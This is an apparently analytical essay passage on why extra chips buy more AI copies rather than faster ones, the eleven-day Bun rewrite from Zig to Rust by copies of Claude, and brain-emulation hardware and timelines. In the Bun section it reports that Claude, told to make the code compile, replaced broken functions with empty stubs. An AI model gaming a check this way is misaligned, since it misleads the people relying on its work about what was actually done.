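It is much easier to use spare chips to run more copies of a model than to make each copy faster. A model generates tokens one after another, and the chips have to read all its active parameters from memory for each token. Suppose those parameters take up 100 gigabytes, spread over eight H100s. Each H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so the eight together need about 3.7 milliseconds to read them all. That limits each conversation to about 270 tokens per second, however quickly the chips do arithmetic.

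Erdil gives the number of conversations that can share each reading of the parameters before arithmetic becomes the limit:

conversations = (bytes per parameter × FLOP/s) ÷ (2 × bytes per second from memory)

For an H100 with two-byte parameters, this is about 300. Up to that point, another short conversation costs almost nothing and barely slows the others. Measurements show a weaker version of this pattern. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) reports that going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests in a test on Nvidia's A800 chips cut costs by a factor of 2.6.

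The obvious way to speed up one conversation is to spread the parameters over more chips, so that each has less to read. However, the chips have to exchange results about four times in every layer, the stages that a network works through in order. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, with *G* chips and *L* layers,

time per token = parameter bytes ÷ (*G* × memory speed) + 8 microseconds × *L* × (√*G* − 1)

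The first term shrinks as *G* grows, but the second, which is the delay from communication, gets longer. For the 100-gigabyte model with 80 layers, the formula gives:

| Chips | Reading memory | Communication delay | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.7 ms | 1.2 ms | 4.9 ms | 204 |
| 16 | 1.9 ms | 1.9 ms | 3.8 ms | 264 |
| 21 | 1.4 ms | 2.3 ms | 3.7 ms | 269 |
| 32 | 0.9 ms | 3.0 ms | 3.9 ms | 256 |
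| 64 | 0.5 ms | 4.5 ms | 4.9 ms | 202 |
| 256 | 0.1 ms | 9.6 ms | 9.7 ms | 103 |

The model runs fastest on 21 chips, and it runs no faster on 64 than on eight. Engineers would connect a very large group differently, so a real system wouldn't slow down this much, but it would gain little from the extra chips. A developer with 30,000 GPUs can't use them all to make one copy of this model think faster. If communication were instant, eight times as many chips could make a model four times as fast for only twice the cost per token, and developers could keep multiplying the chips this way indefinitely.

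Software can get around part of the limit. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then generates one itself. This saves time because checking several tokens takes about as long as generating one. The output has the same statistical distribution as if the large model had generated every token. Erdil estimates that the method roughly doubles a large model's speed at the same cost per token, if the large model accepts 80% of the predicted tokens.

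He then uses a more detailed model of the hardware to calculate the highest possible speed for several models on H100s, ignoring cost, and compares it with a speed that gives customers good value:

| Model | Highest speed (tokens per second) | Good-value speed (tokens per second) | Cost per million tokens at good-value speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 116 | $1.10 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 199 | 128 | $0.54 |
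| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 61 | $1.31 |
| GPT-4 | 106 | 61 | $4.53 |

The figures for GPT-4 depend on a leaked description of its design. In every case, unlimited spending would at most double the speed that gives good value for money. Measured speeds were in the same range. In 2024, the fastest commercial service on Nvidia chips delivered about 150 tokens per second from Llama 3 70B, at 90 cents per million tokens, and about 400 from the much smaller Llama 3 8B, at 20 cents.

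Customers apparently valued speed highly. To match the prices and speeds that companies offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that a token's value rose with about the cube of generation speed, so doubling the speed made a token worth about eight times as much. If customers wanted speed that badly and still got only about a hundred tokens per second from large models, the technology probably limited the speed.

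Newer chips have raised the top speed of a single copy slowly. Erdil calculates that, without speculative decoding, Llama 3 70B could reach at most 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on its successor, the A100, and 152 on the H100. Peak computing power rose about tenfold from the V100 to the H100, but the top speed of one copy rose by only 45%. Ordinary processors have followed the same pattern since 2004, with total work growing faster than speed.

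Specialised chips are faster, though by less than their specifications suggest. Groq's chip for running language models has memory up to 24 times as fast as that of Nvidia's H100, but in 2024 Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the best one on Nvidia hardware, because communication delays remained. More recently, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running AI agents, a measure based on memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Such growth allows more copies to run, but it doesn't necessarily make each copy much faster.

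Larger models are also slower. Erdil's rule of thumb, for models that use all their parameters on every token, is that speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. A model 100 times as large would write at a tenth of the speed, even on the best number of chips for its size. So a developer that uses surplus computing power to run a larger, more capable system gives up some serial speed.

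### Is the hardware a million times faster than a brain?

These limits undermine the comparison between neurons and processors that Yudkowsky made in 2008. One tick of a processor's clock is too short for any useful step of thought. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* reports that Nvidia's A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, for even the smallest multiplication of two tables of numbers. A multiplication big enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model of early 2024 did about 200 of these larger multiplications in a row for each token, which takes 20 milliseconds and allows only 50 tokens per second.

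In the comments on the post, an engineer who works on AI chips replied that none of this is a law of nature. A chip could have a separate circuit for every connection in the network, as the brain does, and might then run one to two million times faster than a brain. The engineer estimated that building a model the size of GPT-3 this way would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100 contains. The post's author objected that a chip with as many circuits as the brain has connections would cover about two square kilometres. Light would take so long to cross it that a single clock for the whole chip could tick only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer answered that designers would divide the circuits among thousands of chips, each working on part of one layer.

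Neither of them showed that such a machine would work, or that anyone would pay for it. The engineer expected most buyers to prefer slower systems that share hardware among many users, because those systems get more value from the same silicon. Nobody has built these chips, so they aren't part of a hardware overhang.

### Comparing tokens with human thought

People speak at about 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 3 tokens per second for speech and 5 for reading. A model that writes 100 tokens per second produces text 30 times as fast as a person speaks and almost 20 times as fast as a person reads. Its advantage in reading is greater, because it can process thousands of prompt tokens at the same time.

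A model that writes faster than a person doesn't necessarily think faster, because tokens are not units of thought. Suppose a mathematician solves a problem in one minute, and a model needs 12,000 tokens of reasoning to solve it. At 100 tokens per second, far faster than the mathematician could write, the model takes two minutes. A smaller model would write faster, but it might need more tokens or fail to solve the problem.

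People also do a lot of thinking without words, and nobody knows how many tokens it would take to do the same work. The forum post compares computing power instead. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, which was also Carlsmith's central estimate, it has enough computing power to run a leading model of early 2024 at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. The post concluded that AI models didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. That goes too far, because a brain can't run a language model, and someone waiting for a report cares when it arrives. But the speed at which a model writes doesn't prove that it thinks quickly.

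One participant in the discussion claimed that whenever people have got a computer to do a task at all, it has done it far faster than humans. The author replied that computers multiply numbers at least ten billion times faster than people but write text only about 20 times faster than a person types. As a counterexample, he added that in 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers needed orders of magnitude more time than the best human players to match them. Another participant made the weaker claim that whenever a machine-learning system reaches human level, it can be run significantly faster than a human. That may be true of most current systems, but the claim leaves the size of the speedup unspecified.

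The overhang ratio needs a measure of speed that doesn't depend on how a system thinks. The best available measure is the elapsed time an AI takes to finish a project, compared with the time people take to finish the same project to the same standard.

### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to move Bun, his program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the move took 11 days and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have taken about a year.

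Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code. He tried the method on three files, then set copies of Claude to work on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

Sumner isn't neutral, since he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Nobody can check how long the three engineers would have taken, but the Rust version is real. Willison (2026), an independent blogger, searched his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found a version of Bun that had not yet had a regular release. He considered this convincing evidence that Anthropic was already using the Rust version.

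The AI team finished the project in 11 days, about 33 times as fast as Sumner's three engineers would have, mostly because it had many copies working without a break. The engineers would have worked 2,000 hours each, or 6,000 in total. The 64 copies, running day and night, worked almost 17,000 hours. On those figures, each copy did about 21 minutes of an engineer's work per hour.

This is a low estimate of each copy's speed, because 64 was the peak number of copies and the average was probably lower. If only a third of them were running on average, each worked about as fast as an engineer. The figures give no evidence that individual copies worked dozens of times faster than a person, even though each could write code much faster than anyone types.

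The token counts help explain why. The 64 copies wrote 690 million tokens over 11 days, only about 11 tokens per second each, which is close to the 10 assumed in the calculation of the training surplus. They also read 5.9 billion tokens of new input, more than eight for every token they wrote, and their requests reused another 72 billion tokens that the system had already processed. They had to read code, check one another's work and wait for other programs to finish.

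Bun also gives a more realistic way to count the workers in a training surplus. The project used 6.6 billion tokens of new input and output, or about 6,900 per second over the 11 days. At 5.2 million tokens per second, the example cluster could run 750 such projects at once. Since each would do three engineer-years of work in 11 days, the cluster would match about 75,000 full-time engineers, or 7,500 if it ran the model a tenth as efficiently as it trained it. This estimate leaves out the small amount of computation needed to reuse old input. It also assumes that there are 750 projects as suitable as this one.

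At Anthropic's public prices, the work cost about $165,000, or $55,000 for each engineer-year it replaced. Few projects would suit AI so well. The old code specified exactly what the new code had to do, and more than a million existing automatic checks could test whether it did. Translating a working program is also much easier to divide among 64 workers than designing a new one.

### What still takes time

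Even so, writing the code took only a small part of the 11 days. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the copies of Claude finished their first draft in about two days, but none of it worked yet. Fixing the roughly 16,000 compiler errors Sumner counted took about 12 more hours. If Claude had written the first draft instantly, the project would still have taken about nine days, so it would have been only 1.2 times as fast.

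Most of the remaining time went into getting the program to pass its tests. Some tests took more than a minute each, and others deliberately used up the computer's network connections or started about 10,000 programs at once. The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Two days after the first run on Bun's full set of test computers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. The Linux versions took another day and a half to pass everything, and Windows took longer. A faster model would have found some fixes sooner, but it would still have had to wait for the tests.

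The copies also interfered with each other. Within two minutes of the start of the first large run, they were using commands that hid or erased one another's unfinished work. Giving each copy its own set of files would have filled the disk, so Sumner settled on four sets, each shared by 16 copies. Later, a single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes. An owner of 500,000 copies would face the same difficulties on a much larger scale and would need disks, test machines and working methods suited to it.

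Sumner watched the work for most of the 11 days. When he asked Claude to make all the code compile, Claude replaced some broken functions with empty ones, so he had to change the instructions. The finished version introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. Claude Code began using the new Bun on 17 June, 34 days after Sumner merged it into the main project. On 19 July, Willison found that the latest regular release still predated the merge. Checking that the program was reliable took several times as long as writing it.

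Software is a favourable case, because most of its tests run on computers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Institutions also cause delays. In 2020, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the rules required 15 days' public notice. Half a million fast researchers might have designed a vaccine sooner, but they couldn't have shortened the notice period.

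MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if technology advanced ten times as fast but people thought no faster, it would be like technology advancing at its normal pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the time to approve, supervise and adapt to each change.

Davidson's model of takeoff includes these delays through a standard economic formula. A simple version, with equal weight on thinking and on everything else that research needs, is

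output = (½ × thinking^ρ + ½ × everything else^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a negative value means that a shortage of either limits output. Davidson thought −0.5 fitted the most similar cases in economics. With that value, a hundred times as much thinking raises output only 3.3-fold if nothing else changes, and even unlimited thinking can't raise it more than fourfold. Astral Codex Ten describes a sceptic's view in which the first few thousand AIs would do all the work that doesn't need another training run or a new chip factory, and the rest would sit idle until the run or factory was finished.

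The fourfold limit depends on the equal weights and on everything else staying fixed. Davidson's full model also lets hardware and software improve, and it still predicts a rapid takeoff. Astral Codex Ten thought the model could avoid a rapid takeoff only with settings that don't match how real economies have behaved, but conceded that 100 million researchers without bodies would be so unusual that past experience might be a poor guide.

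## How suddenly would brain emulations arrive, and how fast would the first ones run?

Training a model takes much more computing power than running it, so the developer starts with a surplus once training ends. A brain emulation would need no comparable training, because a scan of an adult brain would already include what that person has learned. The surplus available for running emulations would depend on how long powerful enough computers had existed before everything else was ready.

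Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, says brain emulation requires scanning, cell models and computing power. The scan must record brain tissue in enough spatial and chemical detail to show which cells connect and how. The cell models describe how each type of cell changes its internal state in response to incoming signals and what signals it sends out. Engineers would fit the models to the scan, connect them in the same pattern as the original brain, and run the result on a large parallel computer.

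Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding why its overall arrangement works. A reader of his blog asked why anyone would need a scan, since people who could model brain cells well enough for that could start with a baby's brain. But a newborn's brain is already wired, so they would still need either a scan of one or a model of how brains grow.

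A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of the guide to Bostrom's book, gave a general reason to expect emulation to arrive abruptly. The participant observed that technology almost always improves smoothly, but that emulation would mean stealing a finished design. If an advanced civilisation kept its inventions in a locked store nearby, small improvements in lock-picking would bring nothing until the door opened. Another participant replied that partial understanding could be useful too, because there are many steps between borrowing a few principles from the brain and copying it in detail. How abrupt the change would be depends largely on which requirement people meet last.

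### What if each requirement came last?

In 2009, IBM announced a simulation of a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, more than a cat's brain has. Its supercomputer took 500 seconds to simulate 5 seconds of activity and used 1.4 megawatts. DARPA, the American military research agency, was spending at least $40 million on a processor that would imitate a mammal's brain. In *Bad Emulation Advance*, Hanson called this big news but not good news, because faster hardware made it less likely that computing power would be the last requirement for brain emulation to be met.

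He would prefer computing power to be the last requirement met. The first emulations would then be expensive, and they would take over jobs slowly as their costs fell. Computing improves steadily and many companies compete to supply it, so people could anticipate the change, and no single group would be likely to control it.

Scanning is his second choice. It also improves fairly gradually, but the industry is small, so a surprise investment could put one team well ahead. Scanning is also all-or-nothing, because one successful scan is enough to make billions of copies. By the time anyone scanned a hundredth person, copies of the first few might already hold most of the jobs.

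Hanson thinks the worst case would be for cell modelling to be the last requirement met. Progress there depends on insight, which is hard to predict, and a sudden breakthrough could give one group a large economic and military advantage while displacing ordinary workers. A small example of such a breakthrough, from cryptography, came up in the reading group. The designer of a cipher called Nimbus thought breaking it would require trying up to 2^128 keys. Less than a year after the cipher was published, someone found a way to break it in about 2^10 steps.

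Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, agree that the order of research matters. They think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. More tentatively, they suggest that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. That conflicts with Hanson's ranking, since early scanning makes it more likely that cell modelling comes last. But having scans of many people would avoid the problem he saw with late scanning, which was an economy filled with copies of one person.

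According to the same paper, emulation seems comparatively safe if computer security is good enough for owners to keep control of their processors, but its arrival is more likely to destabilise international politics if processing time is easy to steal. Theft would matter most if emulation arrived after a long delay, when the world's computers could run a great many emulations.

Hanson and Shulman argued about the consequences in the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky published. Hanson expected dozens of groups to start projects once a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought the leading project would be at most about a year ahead. He also expected information to leak to its rivals.

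Shulman replied that a year could be decisive. The leading project could scan a few skilled people who shared its aims, buy up existing hardware in several countries and use it to run copies of those people at high speed. It would then have millions of experts, all starting with the same goals, instead of the thousands it could have hired before. A government could hand over its country's server farms, which Shulman thought would allow many millions of copies to run at human speed immediately.

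Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He also argued that a group good at making emulations isn't necessarily good at making them cheaper, and that anyone with money can invest in research. Shulman answered that the leader would get far more research for its money, because it could rent hardware and run its own emulated engineers while everyone else had to hire people. Miller objected that a rival with good prospects could still raise whatever capital it needed.

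Who is right depends partly on which technology arrives last. Shulman assumed that the first useful emulations would cost less to run than skilled people cost to employ, and that existing server farms could run millions of them. That is plausible if cell models arrive last, after computers have been improving for decades. If computing power arrives last, the leader can afford only a few copies, which add little to its existing staff, and its rivals have time to catch up.

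### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how likely each order is. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the results. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures, and in each one

arrival date = the latest of the dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience

The hardware date is when a project's budget first buys enough computing power to run one emulation at human speed. To find it, the model picks how much detail an emulation needs, which determines the computing power required. It then picks a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely, and fits an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data on computer performance to project a future trend that eventually levels off.

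For the other two dates, serious research starts at a random time within 30 years. Scanning then takes about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 years. The time needed for neuroscience, which here means turning a scan into a working model, has a standard deviation of 30 years because Sandberg found it the hardest part to predict.

Half of the successful runs produced an emulation by 2064, and the middle half of them fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. The results depend heavily on the hardware trend:

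| Hardware trend | Median arrival | Hardware last | Neuroscience last | Scanning last | Hardware never sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, main data | 2064 | 56% | 35% | 8% | 20% of runs |
| S-curve, data from Nordhaus | 2059 | 32% | 51% | 17% | 51% of runs |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | None |

Sandberg measured the hardware surplus at arrival by how many emulations a million dollars would buy, which he called the overshoot. He chose a million dollars because an emulation at that price would roughly compete with a human worker. When hardware came last, the overshoot was always between 0.001 and 1, because the budget had only just become large enough for one emulation. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the overshoot was often below 1,000, but the upper quarter of the distribution reached several billion and the upper tenth reached 10^16,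 more than a million emulations for every person alive today.

As Sandberg cautions, those extreme results shouldn't be taken literally. In 5% of his hardware trends, a dollar in 2100 buys at least 3 × 10^52 instructions per second. He cites a physical limit of about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter, so even if each instruction handled only one bit, the one-dollar computer would have to weigh about 300 kilograms and run at the limit. He acknowledges that the other inputs are mostly his own guesses.

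The difference between the cases is more reliable than the percentages. If hardware comes last, there is almost no surplus, and people get plenty of warning because researchers can emulate smaller animals while they wait for computers that can handle a human brain. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough may come long after most people have stopped paying attention. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom also notes that the order affects how much warning there will be.

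### How much computing power would one emulation need?

The answer depends on how much detail a brain model can leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, lists levels of detail with an estimate for each:

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s at human speed |
|---|---|
| Connections and simple neurons that fire or stay silent | 10^18 |
| Voltages in each part of a neuron | 10^22 |
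| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 |
| Proteins | 10^26 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 |

Sandberg centred his 2014 model near the level of simulating neurons' voltages in detail. The physicist Richard Jones has argued that emulation would have to work at the molecular level and is therefore infeasible. Emulation at either level would need far more computing power than Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, because it has to reproduce how the brain works as well as perform the same tasks.

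The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) reviews progress in worms, zebrafish, fruit flies, mice and humans. The more detailed of its two human models divides each neuron into five sections and calculates the voltage in each. It also tracks how a synapse strengthens or weakens for a moment after use. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post, takes the computing needs from the report's published data. The model moves forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 for each simulated second, and at human speed it needs

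neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 million FLOP/s = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s

synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 80,000 FLOP/s = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Running one emulation at human speed would take about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 98% of it for synapses. The Colossus supercomputer would run one at slightly less than half human speed, assuming it has the 100,000 H100s implied by its peak of about 10^20 FLOP/s. The report compares the emulation's requirement with that peak, which looks sufficient for seven emulations. But the peak includes circuits that only multiply large tables of numbers, which suits neural networks and not brain simulations. Without those circuits, an H100 does about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic instead of 10^15.

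Memory bandwidth is an even tighter limit. Storing 16 bytes for each synapse takes 2.7 petabytes (2.7 million gigabytes), and reading all of it 10,000 times a second would take the bandwidth of about nine million H100s.

Most of that effort would be wasted. Neurons fire only a few times a second on average, so at almost every step, nothing happens at almost every synapse. A program can instead leave a synapse alone until a signal arrives and then calculate in one go how its state has changed since the last signal. Each synapse would need about 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000 if neurons fire once a second:

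| | Updating every step | Updating when a signal arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Neurons | 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Total | 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s |

The theoretical saving is about 44-fold. The post's estimate for practice is 10- to 50-fold, and the low end is easier to defend because published tests of the method cover only networks small enough to fit on one chip.

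The program still has to keep every synapse in memory, even inactive ones. Learning requires extra data about each synapse, which roughly doubles the total to 5 petabytes. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces this to 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one emulation needs about 44,000 H100s, even though about 5,000 could do the arithmetic.

The post gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with a central estimate of 20,000. The hardware calculations are in appendices that the author describes as less polished and mostly written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. The multiplications are correct, and the announcement *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* also names memory capacity as a main hardware bottleneck. But the central estimate depends on deleting a large share of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed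 brain simulation. According to an appendix, if the data for learning have to stay exact, the emulation would need 4.5 petabytes of memory, or about 56,000 H100s. Without deleting synapses, 40,000 to 60,000 is a more defensible range.

Even that may be too low, because the figures above count only neurons and synapses. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an article published alongside the 2025 report, argues that any viable emulation must also include certain cells that aren't neurons and the systems that adjust the activity of whole brain regions.

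If each emulation needed 20,000 H100-equivalents, the Colossus 2 data centre could run 75 of them, compared with 1.5 million human-level systems on Carlsmith's central estimate. The post uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations if they used all of that hardware. But H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, so a newer chip with more memory per unit of arithmetic could hold more of an emulation than you would expect from its rating.

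The world probably has enough hardware for the first emulation, unless emulation needs much more detail than the 2025 model includes. If an emulation needs 10^22 FLOP/s to run at human speed, as the roadmap estimates, Colossus 2 would run it at about a hundredth of that speed.

### Could an emulation run much faster than a person?

Hanson assumes that the cost of an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, up to about ten million times human speed, so paying a million times more would buy an emulation that thinks a million times faster. Much of the society he describes depends on this assumption. For example, a company could replace its top 21 managers with a single manager who runs 21 times as fast, which would eliminate the meetings among them.

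On current chips, even that manager would be too fast. An emulation runs in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before they can begin the next. They have 100 microseconds for each step at human speed and 20 at five times human speed. With 20,000 H100s, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons, which takes about 11 microseconds per step if the chip runs at its peak. At five times human speed, that leaves 9 microseconds for the synapses and for communication between chips. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, which isn't enough time even for the neurons. The post therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed.

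More chips would help somewhat, because each would have fewer neurons to process. Suppose the other 9 microseconds stay the same however many chips there are:

| H100s | Time for neurons | Total time per step | Speed relative to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22 µs | 31 µs | 3.2 |
| 20,000 | 11 µs | 20 µs | 5 |
| 40,000 | 5.5 µs | 14.5 µs | 6.9 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 µs | 10.1 µs | 9.9 |

Ten times as many chips would only double an emulation's speed. With 200,000 chips, one emulation could run at ten times human speed, or ten could run at five times human speed and together do five times as much thinking. As with language models, spare chips are better used to run more copies than to speed up one.

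Better engineering could shorten the 9 microseconds. Signals between distant parts of a brain take several milliseconds, so chips that simulate distant regions might not need to exchange data at every step. But a signal needs at least a microsecond to cross a 300-metre data centre, and at 100 times human speed, a whole step lasts only one microsecond. The post concludes that no number of chips would make an emulation run faster than 100 times human speed.

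Actual simulations are much slower. In 2024, researchers simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs at about 1/120 of real time. An emulation running at five times human speed would have to be 600 times faster than that, while simulating neurons in more detail. If the first emulation arrived soon, it might well run slower than a person.

The cost of speed on this hardware isn't proportional either. An emulation needs almost as many chips at human speed as at five times human speed, because it has to fit in memory either way. At $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, so each hour of thinking costs $40,000 at human speed but only $8,000 at five times human speed. Extra speed adds almost nothing to the hourly cost until the emulation reaches the limit, after which it soon becomes unaffordable.

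Slowing an emulation down saves little money unless its operator also moves it to cheaper storage. Hanson suggests that retired emulations could run very cheaply at a thousandth of normal speed. If they stayed in fast memory, they would cost about as much as working ones, so the operator would have to keep them on disks and load them for short periods.

Hanson's figure of ten million times human speed would require a different kind of machine. At that speed, each 0.1-millisecond step would last 10 trillionths of a second. Light travels 3 millimetres in that time and a 3 GHz processor completes a thirtieth of a cycle, so no conventional chip could work through a list of neurons. The machine would need a separate circuit with built-in memory for every neuron and synapse, and all the circuits would have to work at once without waiting for a shared clock. It would also have to be about as small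 as a brain. Nerve signals travel at up to about 100 metres a second, and light is three million times faster, so a brain-sized machine of this kind might run millions of times faster than a brain.

Heat would be a serious obstacle to running a machine the size of a human head ten million times faster than a brain. A brain uses about 20 watts, so an equally efficient machine running at that speed would use 200 megawatts. The machine would have to be far more efficient than the brain, but H100s are far less efficient, since 20,000 of them use about 14 megawatts to run a single emulation at roughly human speed.

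Hanson considers how the speed of light limits communication between emulations, but not within one. He calculates that two emulations running 16 times faster than humans could converse naturally up to about 1,000 kilometres apart, while at 16 million times human speed they would have to be within a metre. When a single emulation is spread across a data centre full of GPUs, the speed of light becomes a limit at a much lower running speed.

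### Scanning and cell models in late 2026

Scientists have mapped the connections in the brains of fruit flies and larval zebrafish, but not in a whole mouse brain. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, a mouse 70 million and a human 86 billion. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, calls recent progress in high-speed electron microscopy extraordinary but says that recording detailed activity in living brains remains difficult.

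The main obstacle to scanning a human brain is now its size. Electron microscopes can easily resolve synapses, but the brain has to be cut into tens of millions of thin slices. By the 2026 post's figures, twenty of the fastest machines would take about four years to scan a mouse brain, and a human brain is 2,400 times larger. Scanning a human brain would therefore take one of these machines about 190,000 years and cost about $100 billion.

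Expansion microscopy might be much cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to at least 16 times its original width, so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. They can also stain particular proteins, which are mostly indistinguishable under electron microscopes. With the current method, one microscope would take 900,000 years to scan a human brain. Faster microscopes exist, and the post estimates that combining them with the best tissue preparation would cut this to 16,000 years, so 16,000 microscopes costing about $4 billion in total could finish in a year. Nobody has yet combined the two at the necessary resolution.

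Turning the images into a wiring diagram has cost more than making the images. A 2023 estimate cited by Asimov Press put imaging a mouse brain at $200–300 million and checking the computer's tracing at $7–21 billion. In one cubic millimetre of human brain, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours. But software is quickly taking over this work, and better AI would reduce it further.

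Cell modelling is further behind, and the best evidence comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*. It has about 300 neurons and 6,200 synapses, and scientists have had its wiring diagram for nearly forty years. Emulating it at the level of detail in the 2025 human model would take only about 1.5 × 10^9 FLOP/s, which ordinary computers have supplied for more than twenty years. Current models reproduce some of its behaviour, such as crawling, but none emulates a particular worm, and the best of them can't learn. Scientists still lack a good enough account of its cells. Once they have one, a single H100 should have enough arithmetic capacity to run tens of thousands of worms, so a large hardware overhang already exists for this animal.

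The worm may be unusually hard to emulate for its size, because most of its neurons communicate through gradual changes in voltage instead of the sharp pulses common in mammals. But work on larger brains has the same gap. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, researchers can now simulate entire small nervous systems and simplified versions of mammal-sized brains. Models of the whole fruit fly brain reproduce the known activity of some circuits.

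Learning is the hardest part to emulate. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds, but less well how synapses change over hours and days. Most current models leave those changes out. An emulation without them might behave normally for seconds or minutes but couldn't form a lasting memory. The changes are also hard to observe, because scanning a synapse in enough detail destroys it, so researchers can't scan the same one again the next day.

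Small errors in an emulation could matter. The post points out that common drugs, lack of sleep and single genetic differences all affect how people learn or behave. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might start out sane and then gradually become less like the original person, as if it were permanently drugged.

One way to find the rules is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them at a chosen moment and examine their chemistry. The post estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million about $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation, so progress may be slow for lack of effort as well as ideas.

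### How much warning would people have?

Cell modelling therefore looks likely to be solved last of the three, which is the order Hanson feared most. In Sandberg's 2014 model, hardware came last in the largest share of runs, but he assumed that emulation would probably need far more computing power than the 2026 estimate does. If the newer figure is right, computers are already powerful enough, and only the other two requirements remain to be met.

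The surplus could then become very large. Suppose the cell models work in 2046. If computing power per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, running an emulation would cost about $14 an hour instead of $40,000, and the first successful project could immediately afford thousands of them. If computing power per dollar doubles only every 4.8 years, an emulation would still cost about $2,200 an hour. Both figures assume that memory gets cheaper as quickly as arithmetic, which is doubtful given the current shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

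A breakthrough in cell modelling wouldn't produce a human emulation immediately. Researchers would first test their models on worms, flies and mice. A human has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse, so an emulated mouse might need fewer than 20 H100s, which any well-equipped laboratory could run. If the emulated mouse remembered a maze the original had learned and could learn a new one, that would be a clear warning that human emulation could follow. Researchers would still have to scan a human brain, and preparing the tissue alone would take several weeks, however many microscopes they had.

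Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour scanning human brains in advance and storing the data. This would remove that delay, because the first project with working cell models could start running emulations of people at once. But a scan made too early might miss a molecule that turns out to matter, and since scanning destroys the brain, nobody could scan it again.

Human-level AI could also change the order. The post's author expects it to arrive before emulation, probably within 5 to 10 years. The author thinks it could then help complete an emulation in 6 months at the earliest, and more realistically in over a year. AI could design experiments and trace neurons quickly, but cultured neurons would still take one to three months to mature, and the tissue would need months of processing. In that case, scanning the first human brain could be the last step.

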